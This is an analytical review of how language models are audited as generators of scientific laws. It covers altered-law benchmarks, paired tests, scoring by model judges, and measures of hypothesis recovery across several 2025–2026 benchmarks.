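Simulated worlds take far more work to build than altered equations, so an auditor will have fewer of them. NewtonBench has 108 altered laws, while DiscoverPhysics has 22 worlds, the free-exploration test has 14 altered scenes, and UltraDiscovery has one world that the researchers vary in detail. If a generator passes 11 of 22 worlds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its coverage is about 31 to 69 per cent. If it passes 54 of 108 laws, the interval is about 41 to 59 per cent. The second calculation treats the laws as independent, although all 108 come from 12 originals.

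Wiemann and colleagues say that adding worlds to their set takes human effort, because someone has to think of an interesting world and write its rubric. Yang and colleagues had language models design new scenes from records of earlier explorations. GPT-6 Astra found none of the laws in the three scenes they report. Automation could reduce the work of making worlds, but the auditor would still have to check that each one is solvable. Invented worlds may also not resemble the real unknowns that the audit is meant to represent, whoever designs them.

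Scoring is also harder because an explanation of a hidden group of particles can take many forms, whereas two equations can be compared term by term. The fractional-gravity example shows how a correct explanation might be marked wrong. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for three exact readings, which can be scored without a judge, but a generator with the right theory can still get the readings wrong through an arithmetic mistake.

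### Poor experiments and missing hypotheses

A generator that chooses its own experiments can fail because the right law isn't among the hypotheses it can propose, or because it never collected the data that would have pointed to that law. A generator that will receive its data from human scientists may not need to design experiments.

Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the oscillating world show how much the length of measurements can matter. The force in that world followed $\cos(\pi t/2)$, so it reversed every two units of time. In one run, the model measured its particles over long periods, saw the oscillation and found the law. In the other, it measured over shorter and shorter periods and submitted a $1/r$ attraction that did not change with time.

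A little calculation shows why it saw nothing wrong. If a particle starts at rest and doesn't move far, a constant force shifts it by an amount proportional to $t^2/2$. The oscillating force shifts it by

$$\frac{1-\cos(\pi t/2)}{(\pi/2)^2}$$

At $t=0.25$, this is only 1 per cent less than under the constant force, a difference the noise would easily hide. At $t=2$, it is 59 per cent less.

For any failed run, an auditor can fit both the hidden law and the submitted law to the data that the generator collected. If both fit to within the noise, the experiments were inadequate to distinguish them. If only the hidden law fits, the data were good enough, and the generator either never generated that law or rejected it.

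Giving the generator better data can also help the auditor understand why it failed. Li and colleagues wrote a script that collects all the readings needed for the final prediction in 39 actions, so the evidence was within reach. They then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete record in a single prompt. It still made no exact prediction in 30 attempts, so better experiments alone would not have been enough. The model may have lacked the right hypothesis, or it may have had it and applied it wrongly. The auditor could find out by showing the generator the same data with a short list of candidate laws, including the true one, and asking it to choose.

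| Own experiments | Good data supplied | Good data and list of laws | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Poor experiments |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Missing hypothesis |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Faulty reasoning from the data |

A generator may have more than one of these problems. In UltraDiscovery, only 11 of 512 runs collected all the evidence for even one of the three main conceptual changes, so poor experiments were also a large part of the trouble.

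To test whether choosing experiments helped the generators, Wiemann and colleagues replaced their choices with random ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse with random experiments, so their own choices were useful. The open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests that they gained little from choosing.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 read the records of 50 public-world runs in which it or GPT-5.5 had failed to predict the motion, and assign one main cause to each failure.

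| Main cause | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Experiments did not separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Program failed when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
| Program did not match the explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored signs of a bad fit | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped at the wrong time | 3 | 0 |

By this count, 15 of the 50 failures were missing hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.7 also sorted the same runs by the stage at which they went wrong. It attributed only 8 failures to never considering the right class of law and 16 to having the right idea but the wrong code. The share of failures due to missing hypotheses could therefore be 16 or 30 per cent, depending on the categories. Claude Opus 4.7, which did the sorting, was also one of the two models under study.

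Many of the other failures would count as hits in a coverage audit. In the $1/r^2$ world, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force but failed because their programs mishandled a test particle that passed straight through the source. In the world with three kinds of particle, two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles exerted different forces, then discarded the idea as overfitting. An auditor who read only the final answers would wrongly record that both runs missed this hypothesis.

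## Comparing the true law with its altered version

A generator may score low on altered laws because it relied on memory or because the altered laws are hard. A paired test helps tell these explanations apart. The generator does each task twice, once with the true law and once with an altered version. The auditor keeps everything else the same, including the wording, the variables and their ranges, the number of measurements and attempts, and the scoring rule.

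That last condition is easy to break. Huang and colleagues tested models on real measurements and on simulators running altered laws, but the models received fixed data in one test and chose their own queries in the other. The difference between the two scores is therefore not a paired gap.

### What the gap contains

Suppose an auditor could erase the true laws from the generator's memory and leave its other knowledge intact. Let $C_T$ and $C_A$ be its actual coverage of the true and altered laws, and let $U_T$ and $U_A$ be its coverage after the erasure. The gap then splits into three parts:

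$$C_T-C_A=(C_T-U_T)+(U_T-U_A)+(U_A-C_A)$$

Lost recall, $C_T-U_T$, is the hits that the generator owed to remembering the law. Added difficulty, $U_T-U_A$, is how much harder the altered law would be to find than the true one for a generator that had never met the original. Interference, $U_A-C_A$, is the share of altered laws that the generator misses because it remembers the originals, for instance because it uses up its attempts on them.

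In an invented example, $C_T$ is 80 per cent, $U_T$ is 35, $U_A$ is 25 and $C_A$ is 15. The gap between $C_T$ and $C_A$ is 65 points, of which 45 are lost recall, 10 are added difficulty and 10 are interference. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to lost recall would overstate lost recall by 20 points.

Added difficulty and interference can both be negative. Changing the exponent in Kepler's third law from 1.5 to 1 makes the law simpler. Knowing the textbook law may also help a generator find the altered one, since it suggests which variables matter.

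### Runs that separate the parts

Erasing one law cleanly from a trained model is hard, so the auditor has to estimate the parts from further runs. A cold-recall run on the true laws gives a rough measure of lost recall. The same run on the altered laws should score close to zero, unless the generator can guess the alterations.

The auditor can estimate the added difficulty by giving both versions to a symbolic regression program, which has no memorized laws. If the program finds 70 per cent of the true laws and 60 per cent of the altered ones, the added difficulty probably lowers the generator's score by about ten percentage points. This assumes that the same features make a law hard for both the program and the generator. The auditor can make a second estimate using pairs based on laws absent from the generator's training data, because recall cannot raise its score on the true versions.

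Interference is harder to isolate. One sign of it is a run on an altered law that ends with the textbook formula, like the heat-transfer run in NewtonBench. In that run, Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted $Q=mc\,\Delta T$ after disproving it. Zheng and colleagues show that the model divided the heat implied by its measurements by $mc\,\Delta T$, which should have given a constant, and got 2.76 in one experiment and 1,015 in another. It then tried squaring $c$ and squaring $\Delta T$, found that neither worked, and went back to the original formula. The familiar formula may have narrowed the search, since both variants were based on it. But the model may also have submitted it because it had found nothing better, in which case forgetting the textbook law would not have helped.

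Asking the generator to choose between the true law and its altered version makes a preference for the familiar law easier to see. The same check also detects a missing hypothesis in a simulated world.

### The design of SciGame

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of A-SR, ran a paired test in *SCIGAME* that includes several of these checks. Their benchmark has 20 families of tasks based on classical laws, such as Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and Kepler's third law. Another 24 families use relations from 23 journal papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. One relation gives the price at which a fermentation plant could sell succinic acid, and another gives the temperature at which a mineral in the Earth's mantle changes its crystal structure.

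A language model extracted the recent relations, and a second model checked them against the papers. To exclude memorized laws, the procedure accepts a paper only if its first preprint and its journal version both appeared after the knowledge cutoff that the developer reports for the model under test.

Every family has a true and an altered version, and each version comes in two forms. In open discovery, the model gets a description of the task and has to write the formula itself. In the choice task, which the benchmark calls Identification, it also gets a formula that blends the true law $g$ with the altered law $g'$:

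$$G(x;s)=(1-s)\,g(x)+s\,g'(x)$$

The hidden value of $s$ is always 0 or 1, and the model has to work out which.

The models do each task with no data, with a fixed set of observations (four in the main test), or with experiments they run themselves. A model that runs experiments must maintain at least two hypotheses and predict each result under every hypothesis before it sees the measurement. It submits an answer once its stated confidence in one hypothesis passes a threshold. The simulators round their output to a set resolution but add no noise.

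Zhao and colleagues tested nine models, five of them from OpenAI, and ran every task three times. Each model had 60 runs on true classical laws and 60 on altered ones in each condition, and 72 of each on the recent laws. A run is a loose success if every prediction on a hidden set of inputs falls within a stated tolerance. Strict success also requires the submitted expression to match the hidden law exactly.

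### Results with four observations

No model achieved strict success on any altered classical law in open discovery with four fixed observations. The table gives the strict success rates, in per cent, for five models and the average for all nine.

| Model | Open, classical true | Open, classical altered | Open, recent true | Open, recent altered | Choice, classical true | Choice, classical altered |
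|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 9.7 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 9.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 11.1 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 53.3 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 91.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 18.3 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |
| Average of nine | 52.4 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 83.0 | 58.9 |

The averages in the bottom row come from the benchmark's results table. In their text, Zhao and colleagues give 58.6 per cent for true classical laws, 21.3 for recent true laws and 8.9 for recent altered ones. These figures don't match the rows for the nine models. A second table in their appendix repeats those rows, so the table's lower averages are probably right.

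GPT-5.5 has a gap of 63.3 points on the classical laws. It stated 35.0 per cent of the true laws exactly without any data, so a little over half of its score on them didn't depend on the observations. The other 28 points may come from laws it found from the data, or from laws whose form it remembered and whose constants it took from the data.

On the recent laws, the gap is only 9.7 points. No model stated any of these laws exactly without data, which suggests that the date filter kept memorized formulas out. GPT-6 Astra did achieve loose success on 23.6 per cent of the true ones, probably by deriving them from the descriptions. The 9.7 points are not a reliable measure of added difficulty to subtract from the classical gap, for two reasons. GPT-5.5 solved only 19.4 per cent of the recent true laws, so its gap there could not have exceeded 19.4 points. Zhao and colleagues also altered the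 two collections in different ways, and the changes to the classical laws may be harder to find.

GPT-5.5 did far better in the choice task, where it scored 95.0 per cent on both the true and the altered classical laws. This task takes much less work than discovery, because one well-placed observation $y$ is enough to settle it:

$$s=\frac{y-g(x)}{g'(x)-g(x)}$$

Even so, the result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow the evidence to an unfamiliar law once it has the formula. It didn't propose that formula in open discovery, which is the failure a coverage audit is designed to detect.

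Some of the other models had trouble even choosing the right law. DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 91.7 per cent on the true classical laws and 48.3 per cent on the altered ones. Without data, it had to guess and scored 88.3 per cent and zero, so it evidently favours the familiar formula by default. The 43-point gap that remained with data is the clearest sign of interference in SciGame. Arithmetic mistakes would produce the same gap if the model then fell back on the familiar formula, but the familiar law would still determine its final choice.

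### Testing the zero

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting altered ones. But too little data or an overly strict scoring rule could also produce a score of zero.

Four observations may be too few. The Kepler task has two inputs, the size $a$ of the orbit and its eccentricity $e$, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. The benchmark lists three changes to this law: a new exponent for $a$, a further power of 0.8, and an interaction between $a$ and $e$. It does not make clear whether one task combines all three. If it does, the altered law has roughly the form

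$$P=K\,a^{p}\,\bigl(1+c\,h(a,e)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the orbital period, $K$, $p$ and $c$ are constants and $h$ is an unknown function. For any guess at $h$, three observations can go on fitting the constants, which leaves one to test the guess. Many wrong guesses would pass. The four observations are enough to choose between two finished formulas, but that doesn't make them enough to discover one.

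The runs in which models chose their own experiments support this explanation. The table shows percentage success rates on altered laws in open discovery.

| Model and laws | Four observations, loose | Four observations, strict | Own experiments, loose | Own experiments, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, classical | 20.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5, classical | 18.3 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
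| GPT-5.6 Terra, classical | 15.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, recent | 41.7 | 9.7 | 98.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5, recent | 29.2 | 9.7 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, recent | 30.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

When it chose its own experiments, GPT-6 Astra predicted nearly all the altered laws to within the tolerance, so the familiar laws did not stop it from following the data. Successful runs on the recent altered laws mostly took between 9 and 64 steps, far more than four. Extra fixed data also helped. With eight fixed observations, three of the models achieved loose success on 47 to 65 per cent of the recent altered laws. When they chose their own experiments, they had solved only 28 to 35 per cent after eight steps. Preset experiments therefore worked better on a small budget, and GPT-5.6 Terra's own experiments never matched them on the recent laws.

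The strict scores stayed low even with more data. GPT-6 Astra's 1.7 per cent represents one success in 60 runs. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials. A coverage audit should count a polynomial as a miss if the law has a different form.

The strict rule seems to reject answers that an audit should accept. When GPT-6 Astra ran its own experiments in the choice task on recent true laws, it achieved loose success in 97.2 per cent of runs but strict success in only 48.6 per cent, even though the right formula was in the prompt. The rule accepted most choice-task answers on the altered classical laws, but the models could copy the constants in that task. In open discovery, they had to infer the constants from rounded measurements. If the rule demands exact constants, a model that found the right form but gave an exponent of 1.19 instead of 1.2 would fail.

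Structural recovery would avoid both problems, but SciGame does not report it. GPT-6 Astra's coverage of the altered classical laws could therefore be almost anywhere between 1.7 and 95 per cent.

### Setting the data budget

Before running a paired test, the auditor should check that the data are enough to identify both laws. In the proof that NewtonBench is solvable, Zheng and colleagues call a set of inputs "separating" if two different forms cannot give the same outputs on the whole set, whatever their constants, and if the outputs determine the constants of each form. An auditor can look for such a set by listing plausible rival forms and fitting each one to simulated data.

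SciGame's task about the mantle mineral, davemaoite, shows how this works. The true law gives the transition temperature in kelvin at a pressure $P$ between 36 and 124 gigapascals:

$$T=533+2.4P$$

The altered law replaces $P$ with $36+(P-36)^2/88$. The last column below is a rival invented for this example, $T=593+26.4\times3^{(P-36)/44}$.

| Pressure (GPa) | True law (K) | Altered law (K) | Exponential rival (K) |
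|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 619.4 | 619.4 | 619.4 |
| 58 | 672.2 | 632.6 | 638.7 |
| 80 | 725.0 | 672.2 | 672.2 |
| 102 | 777.8 | 738.2 | 730.2 |
| 124 | 830.6 | 830.6 | 830.6 |

The true and altered laws agree at both ends of the range, so a generator that measured only there could never tell them apart, however often it repeated the measurements. At the midpoint, they differ by 53 kelvin. But the exponential rival also fits all three points, because a form with three free constants can usually fit any three measurements. A fourth measurement at 102 gigapascals distinguishes it, with a difference of 8 kelvin.

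Noise raises the number of measurements needed. Refitting the exponential to all four points reduces its largest error to about 4 kelvin, so the measurement error has to be well below that. If a single measurement had an error of 5 kelvin, averaging 25 repeats at each pressure would reduce it to 1 kelvin.

The auditor should then repeat the exercise with data from the true law. A straight line needs fewer points than a curve, so the true law will often need less data than the altered one. Both tests should use the same inputs and the larger of the two amounts of data. Otherwise the gap between the results will partly reflect the difference in data.

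Zhao and colleagues checked that neither law in a pair could predict the other's observations. This shows that the two laws differ somewhere in the range, but not that four observations rule out other formulas. Some of the fixed sets of observations may not have distinguished even the two laws. In the choice task on recent laws, GPT-6 Astra achieved loose success in 72 to 78 per cent of runs with four fixed observations, but in over 95 per cent after a single experiment of its own.

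### Changing the wording instead of the law

An auditor can also keep the law unchanged and vary how much the prompt reveals about it. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos et al., 2025) does this with 97 physics problems at four levels of context. Level 1 gives the full text of the problem and describes every variable. Level 2 drops the text, and level 3 also drops the descriptions but keeps conventional symbols, such as $m$ for mass. Level 4 replaces the symbols with neutral names such as var_1. At every level, the model can run up to 100 experiments. The table gives the percentage of problems in which it found the right equation.

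| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

Because the equation is the same at every level, a more complicated law can't explain the drop. But lost recall isn't the only cause, since at level 1 a model can often derive the answer from the text by solving the physics problem. The step from level 3 to level 4 removes only the familiar symbols. The two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, solved five and four fewer problems, respectively, after that step.

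The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at levels 1 and 2 but about the same at levels 3 and 4. An audit that used only the full wording would have shown a large improvement, even though Pro was no better at finding equations from little more than the data.

Chen and colleagues also describe problems that models solved only with less context, which would be a form of interference. Their evidence for this is weak. In one problem, about a charged ball in a rotating tube, the correct answer is

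$$\omega=4\sqrt{\frac{13\,kqQ}{23\,mL^3}}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer at level 2, $3.0072\sqrt{|kqQ|/(mL^3)}$, had the right form, and its constant matched the correct value, $4\sqrt{13/23}$, to five figures. The paper presents this answer as a failure. For another problem, the paper suggests that familiar symbols biased the models towards formulas that depend on the ratio of two lengths, $a$ and $r$. The correct formula contains $a/\sqrt{a^2-r^2}$, which also depends only on that ratio.

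A third problem shows that removing context can lead a generator to collect worse data. A beam of light with energy $E$ pushes a moving mirror of mass $m$, and the task is to find the mirror's final speed. The light has a noticeable effect only if $E$ is a substantial fraction of $mc^2$, which is about $9\times10^{16}$ joules for a one-kilogram mirror. At level 2, Gemini chose much smaller energies, so its data showed no change in the mirror's speed, and it repeatedly proposed that the final speed equals the initial speed. Testing the effect of wording alone therefore requires giving the generator the same data at every level.

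Neutral wording can also be used to estimate $U_T$ and $U_A$, because it removes many of the cues that trigger recall. In the invented example, suppose the generator found 35 per cent of the true laws and 25 per cent of the altered ones when the variables had neutral names. The ten-point difference would estimate the added difficulty of the altered laws. The generator's score on altered laws would also have risen from 15 per cent with familiar names to 25 per cent with neutral ones. That rise would be evidence of interference, but would probably underestimate it, since neutral names also take away useful knowledge. Making both comparisons requires testing the generator on true and altered laws with both kinds of wording. SciGame varies only the law, and PhysGym varies only the wording.

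## Scoring the new part of a law separately from the remembered part

Many altered laws keep most of the published formula, so a generator can get much of the answer from memory. Take the Beer–Lambert law. It relates a solution's absorbance $A$, a measure of how much light it absorbs, to the concentration $c$ of the dissolved substance and the length $\ell$ of the light's path:

$$A=\varepsilon\ell c$$

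Suppose an auditor alters it so that absorbance starts to level off at high concentrations:

$$A=\frac{\varepsilon\ell c}{1+0.2c}$$

A generator that recites the textbook law and fits $\varepsilon$ to data with $c$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 will account for 99.5 per cent of the variance in $A$. If the auditor scores by fit, this generator passes without finding anything new. Requiring the exact formula would give it the same failing score as a generator that proposes nonsense. A single pass-or-fail score can't show which part of the law the generator found.

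### Partial credit for the published form

For the altered laws in SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues use a scale with five levels.

| Score | What the submitted formula contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing valid or relevant |
| 0.25 | Relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published form |
| 0.75 | The published form and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The complete altered law |

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compares each submission with the hidden law and can run code to do so. Its instructions are to accept algebraic rearrangements and to penalise missing terms even when the predictions are close. Coefficients normally matter only for raising a score from 0.75 to 1.

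The share of complete laws a model recovers is a much better guide to discovery than its average score, because a program that submitted the published form every time would still average 0.50 on this scale. That would tie it with Claude Opus 4.8 for seventh place among the fourteen models. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.33 without recovering any complete laws. GPT-6 had the highest average, 0.72, and recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of tasks. On the rest it averaged just over 0.5, about the score for submitting the published form.

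The scale doesn't fully separate the published part of a law from the alteration. It has no level for a formula that contains the new term but gets the published part wrong. And if an alteration adds only one term, a formula can't contain most of the added terms without containing all of them, so the 0.75 level has much less meaning. An auditor could avoid both problems by recording two results for each proposal, one for the published part and one for the alteration.

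### Recovery by recall tier

Huang and colleagues report both kinds of recovery for Canon tasks, whose published formula every model could recall without data, and Moat tasks, whose formula no model could. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| Result, average of fourteen models | Canon | Moat |
|---|---|---|
| Published form recovered | 92% | 61% |
| Complete altered law recovered | 12–13% | 12–13% |
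| Complete law, among runs that recovered the published form | about 14% | about 20% |

Coverage is 31 points higher on the famous laws if the auditor counts the published form as a hit, but the difference disappears if only the complete law counts. Counting the published form therefore brings back the inflation that altered laws are meant to remove.

In one Canon task, based on the Beer–Lambert law, all fourteen models found the published form but none found the complete law, so coverage is 100 per cent by the first count and zero by the second.

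Memory may still affect whether models find the new part, even though the rates in the middle row are equal. The alterations may be harder in one tier than in the other, and Canon has only 11 tasks, so a single task can move its average by up to nine points. In the last row, models that reached the published form on Canon tasks went on to the complete law less often. Memory could have hindered them if they stopped once they had a familiar formula. But a run that reaches an unfamiliar published form has probably already made good use of the data, so the difference may instead come from comparing Canon runs with better runs.

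Differences between models are much larger than differences between tiers. Complete recovery ranged from zero for GPT-4o-mini to 42 per cent for GPT-6. On the Moat tasks, GPT-6's rate was 39 per cent, or 18 of 46. This is good evidence that GPT-6 can find new structure in laws whose published form it doesn't reliably recall, but it is a poor estimate of how often, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 54 per cent. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many tasks.

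### Predictive fit and structure

Predictive fit is easier to score than structure because it needs no judge. But in the invented Beer–Lambert example, the missing part would barely affect the fit. The SciLaws-Bench simulators allow noise of up to about a tenth of the total variance. With that much noise, an auditor would need about 160 evenly spread measurements for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the textbook law is wrong.

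Some wrong laws fit the data from one experiment perfectly but fail on another. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for identifying structure before building complex models, gives an example from Mendel's work on peas. Crossing two hybrid plants gives round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's mechanism predicts this ratio, but so does a rule in which each pea is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4. More peas from the same cross could never distinguish the two. Crossing a hybrid with a plant that has wrinkled green peas would distinguish them, because Mendel's mechanism then predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the rule predicts 9:3:3:1 again.

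A generator that picks its own experiments may never run the one it needs to find the law. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol on equations with a narrow peak in a region where the starting data had a gap. Smooth curves fitted to the starting data agreed across the gap, so the common strategy of measuring where candidate laws disagree steered the experiments away from the peak. The models succeeded when they measured inside the gap early and followed up the anomaly they found there.

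Fit is also a weak guide to scientific validity. In SciLaws-Bench, fit and validity agreed for 53.6 per cent of formula pairs, rising only to 66.4 per cent for pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4. But a formula can be valid in this sense without having the right form.

Huang and colleagues report two correlations between fit and structure recovery. Across the fourteen models it was 0.83, so models that fit well on average also tend to recover more structure. Across tasks it was only 0.06 for GPT-6, so its fit on a task was almost no help in predicting whether it would recover the altered law there. But the fit scores come from real measurements and the structure scores from simulators running altered laws, so each pair of scores belongs to two different formulas. With optical crystals, for example, GPT-5.5 fitted the real data worse than the published formula did, then recovered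 the altered law completely. The low correlation is a reason not to substitute one test for the other, but it does not measure how often a well-fitting formula has the wrong form. The materials science problems of Shojaee and colleagues are better evidence on that question because both scores describe the same formulas, which often predicted well but seldom had the right form.

Fit scores can also fail to show progress. GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 in structural recovery (95 per cent interval 8.9 to 19.7), but only 1.2 points higher in fit (95 per cent interval −1.5 to 4.0, which includes zero).

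### The reliability of model judges

Structural scores depend on the judge. The five researchers who checked the recall judge also scored 135 submissions on the five-level scale. GPT-5.4-mini's agreement with them, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, and agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The weighted version is

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

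where $O_{ij}$ is the share of submissions that the judge put at level $i$ and the researchers at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Squaring the difference makes a miss by one level count for a sixteenth as much as a miss by four.

That suits an average score but flatters the judge for the purpose of an audit. The judge matched the researchers exactly on only 90 of the 135 submissions, or 66.7 per cent. Nearly all the other scores were off by a single level. For complete recovery, the only boundary that matters is between 0.75 and 1, and an error of one level there turns a miss into a hit. Because complete recovery is rare, a few false hits can distort it a lot. Suppose that the true rate is 12 per cent, and that the judge recognises 90 per cent of the complete laws but also accepts 5 per cent of the incomplete ones. The reported rate would be

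$$0.12\times0.90+0.88\times0.05=0.152$$

or 15.2 per cent, and nearly three in ten of the hits would be false. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the fourteen models under test, so it judged its own submissions.

The problem is worse when success is rarer still. GPT-4o, which Shojaee and colleagues used as a judge in LLM-SRBench, disagreed with human raters on 7 of 130 problems. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which presents another equation-discovery system, reports single-digit structural recovery rates on that benchmark, so errors at that rate could be as numerous as the successes. The system's developers also read the judge's logs and found that it repeatedly changed the constants of the true equation before comparing it with the submission. They added an instruction that the true equation is always correct. This mistake would be especially damaging with altered laws, because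 a judge that changed the 0.2 in the altered Beer–Lambert law to zero would accept the textbook law as a perfect match.

An auditor can also check some answers by algebra. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), which presents a system that alternates between proposing laws and running experiments, distinguishes strict recovery from containment. Let $\mathcal F^\star$ be the set of formulas that the true law gives as its constants vary, and $\mathcal F(m)$ the same set for a proposed law $m$. Then

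$$\text{strict recovery: } \mathcal F(m)=\mathcal F^\star, \qquad \text{containment: } \mathcal F^\star\subseteq\mathcal F(m)$$

The formula $A=\varepsilon\ell c\,(1+\gamma c)/(1+\beta c)$ contains the altered Beer–Lambert law as the case $\gamma=0$, but it isn't the same law. The checks try up to 60 simplifications to find such cases, such as setting a constant to 0 or 1 or making two constants equal. Containment deserves some credit in a coverage audit, because a later stage could remove the unnecessary term. But it should have its own column, because a formula with enough free constants contains almost any law.

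### Proposals and final submissions

The five-level scale applies only to the final formula a model submits, but coverage counts every formula it proposes, so the 42 per cent for GPT-6 may understate its coverage. GPT-5.5 scored 0.25 on the carbon dioxide task because it submitted the quadratic instead of the exponential it had fitted. A coverage audit should count that run as a hit, as long as the generator passes all its candidates to the next stage.

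On real data, the gap in fit between a model's best candidate and its submission was 0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. This gap measures only fit, so it doesn't show how often a model had the right form but submitted a different one. Huang and colleagues did not measure the gap for the altered laws, where the judge would have had to assess every candidate.

GPT-5.4-mini remained weak at selecting formulas when it had more candidates. Huang and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of the 118 real-data tasks and had it pick the best formula. Going from 5 runs to 20 raised the best available score by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity, but the scores of the formulas it picked rose by less than 2 points on either measure. In 60 per cent of its choices among five formulas, one it passed over was at least as good on both measures and better on one. An auditor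 who looked only at the formulas it picked would conclude that extra runs hardly helped.

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) also separates selection from proposal. It argues that language models are good at supplying useful terms for an equation, and that data should then decide which set of terms to keep. In an audit, a generator might propose the published form in one formula and the new term in another, without ever combining them. The definition of coverage used here counts this as a miss, but a system that recombines terms could still reach the law.

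Scoring every proposal increases the chance of a false hit. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of incorrect formulas, and its errors are independent, a run with 30 incorrect candidates has a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false hit, so every apparent hit needs a further check. The auditor also has to count attempts consistently. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 often fitted more than five formulas in one piece of code, so one of their runs may contain far more attempts than a run by another model. Limiting the number of formulas is therefore fairer than limiting the number of runs.

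*Searching for What Matters* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on OpenHypBench, a set of tasks with several hypotheses planted in the data. Recall (coverage) is the share of planted hypotheses that a system finds, and precision is the share of its proposals that are correct. The best system, HypAgent, had a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.47, and it stayed ahead when every system could make the same number of proposals. Another method had a recall of 0.38 but a precision of only 0.21. Some methods had higher recall partly because they proposed more hypotheses.

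### Scoring a set against every admissible hypothesis

Data often fit more than one hypothesis, and a generator that finds one may miss the rest. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of PhysGym) measures this directly with puzzles small enough to list every hypothesis that fits. In one puzzle, a model is given the parts of a network that respond when one part is disturbed, and has to propose networks that would respond that way. In another, it is given the view of a stack of blocks from above and proposes arrangements that would look the same from above. In the third, it proposes logical formulas linking the traits of parents and offspring.

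With $M$ admissible hypotheses and $N$ proposals, they report three measures:

- **Validity** is the share of the $N$ proposals that fit the observations.
- **Uniqueness** is the share of the $N$ proposals that do not repeat an earlier one.
- **Recovery** is the number of different valid proposals divided by $M$.

Recovery is coverage measured against the full set of admissible hypotheses. The table shows recovery as a percentage for three models that each made as many proposals as there were admissible hypotheses.

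| Model | Networks, smaller sets | Networks, 160 hypotheses | Blocks, 27 hypotheses | Blocks, 125 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 72.4 | 95.1 | 64.8 |
| Grok-4 | 99.8 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 79.2 |

On the larger sets, every proposal from all three models was valid. An auditor who checked only validity would have found nothing wrong, although the models missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the hypotheses.

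Chen and colleagues attribute this to generators that keep returning to a few favourites. If a generator proposes hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h)$ on each independent draw, its expected recovery is

$$\mathbb E[\text{recovery}]=\frac1M\sum_{h}\left[1-(1-p(h))^N\right]$$

Suppose there are 100 hypotheses, of which ten favourites share 99 per cent of the probability equally and the other 90 share the remaining 1 per cent. A hundred draws will recover about 11 different hypotheses, and 300 draws about 13.

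The results in the table are weaker evidence of favourites than they look. A generator that drew each hypothesis with equal probability would recover only about 63 per cent of the set when $N=M$, because many draws would repeat earlier ones. Most of the figures for the larger sets are above that. The models had access to their earlier proposals, which should have helped them avoid repeats and evidently did on the smaller sets. The repeats on the larger sets may have come from failures to keep track of a longer list rather than from favourites.

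The logical formulas gave the lowest recovery. In the hardest setting, GPT-5 recovered 68 per cent of the formulas with up to three operators, but none of the seven models recovered any with four or five. Tripling the number of proposals did not reliably help. Asking for formulas of a set length raised Grok-4's recovery of the longer ones from zero to 17 per cent, but lowered GPT-5's overall recovery. Formula length could also matter for altered laws, since adding a term makes a law longer.

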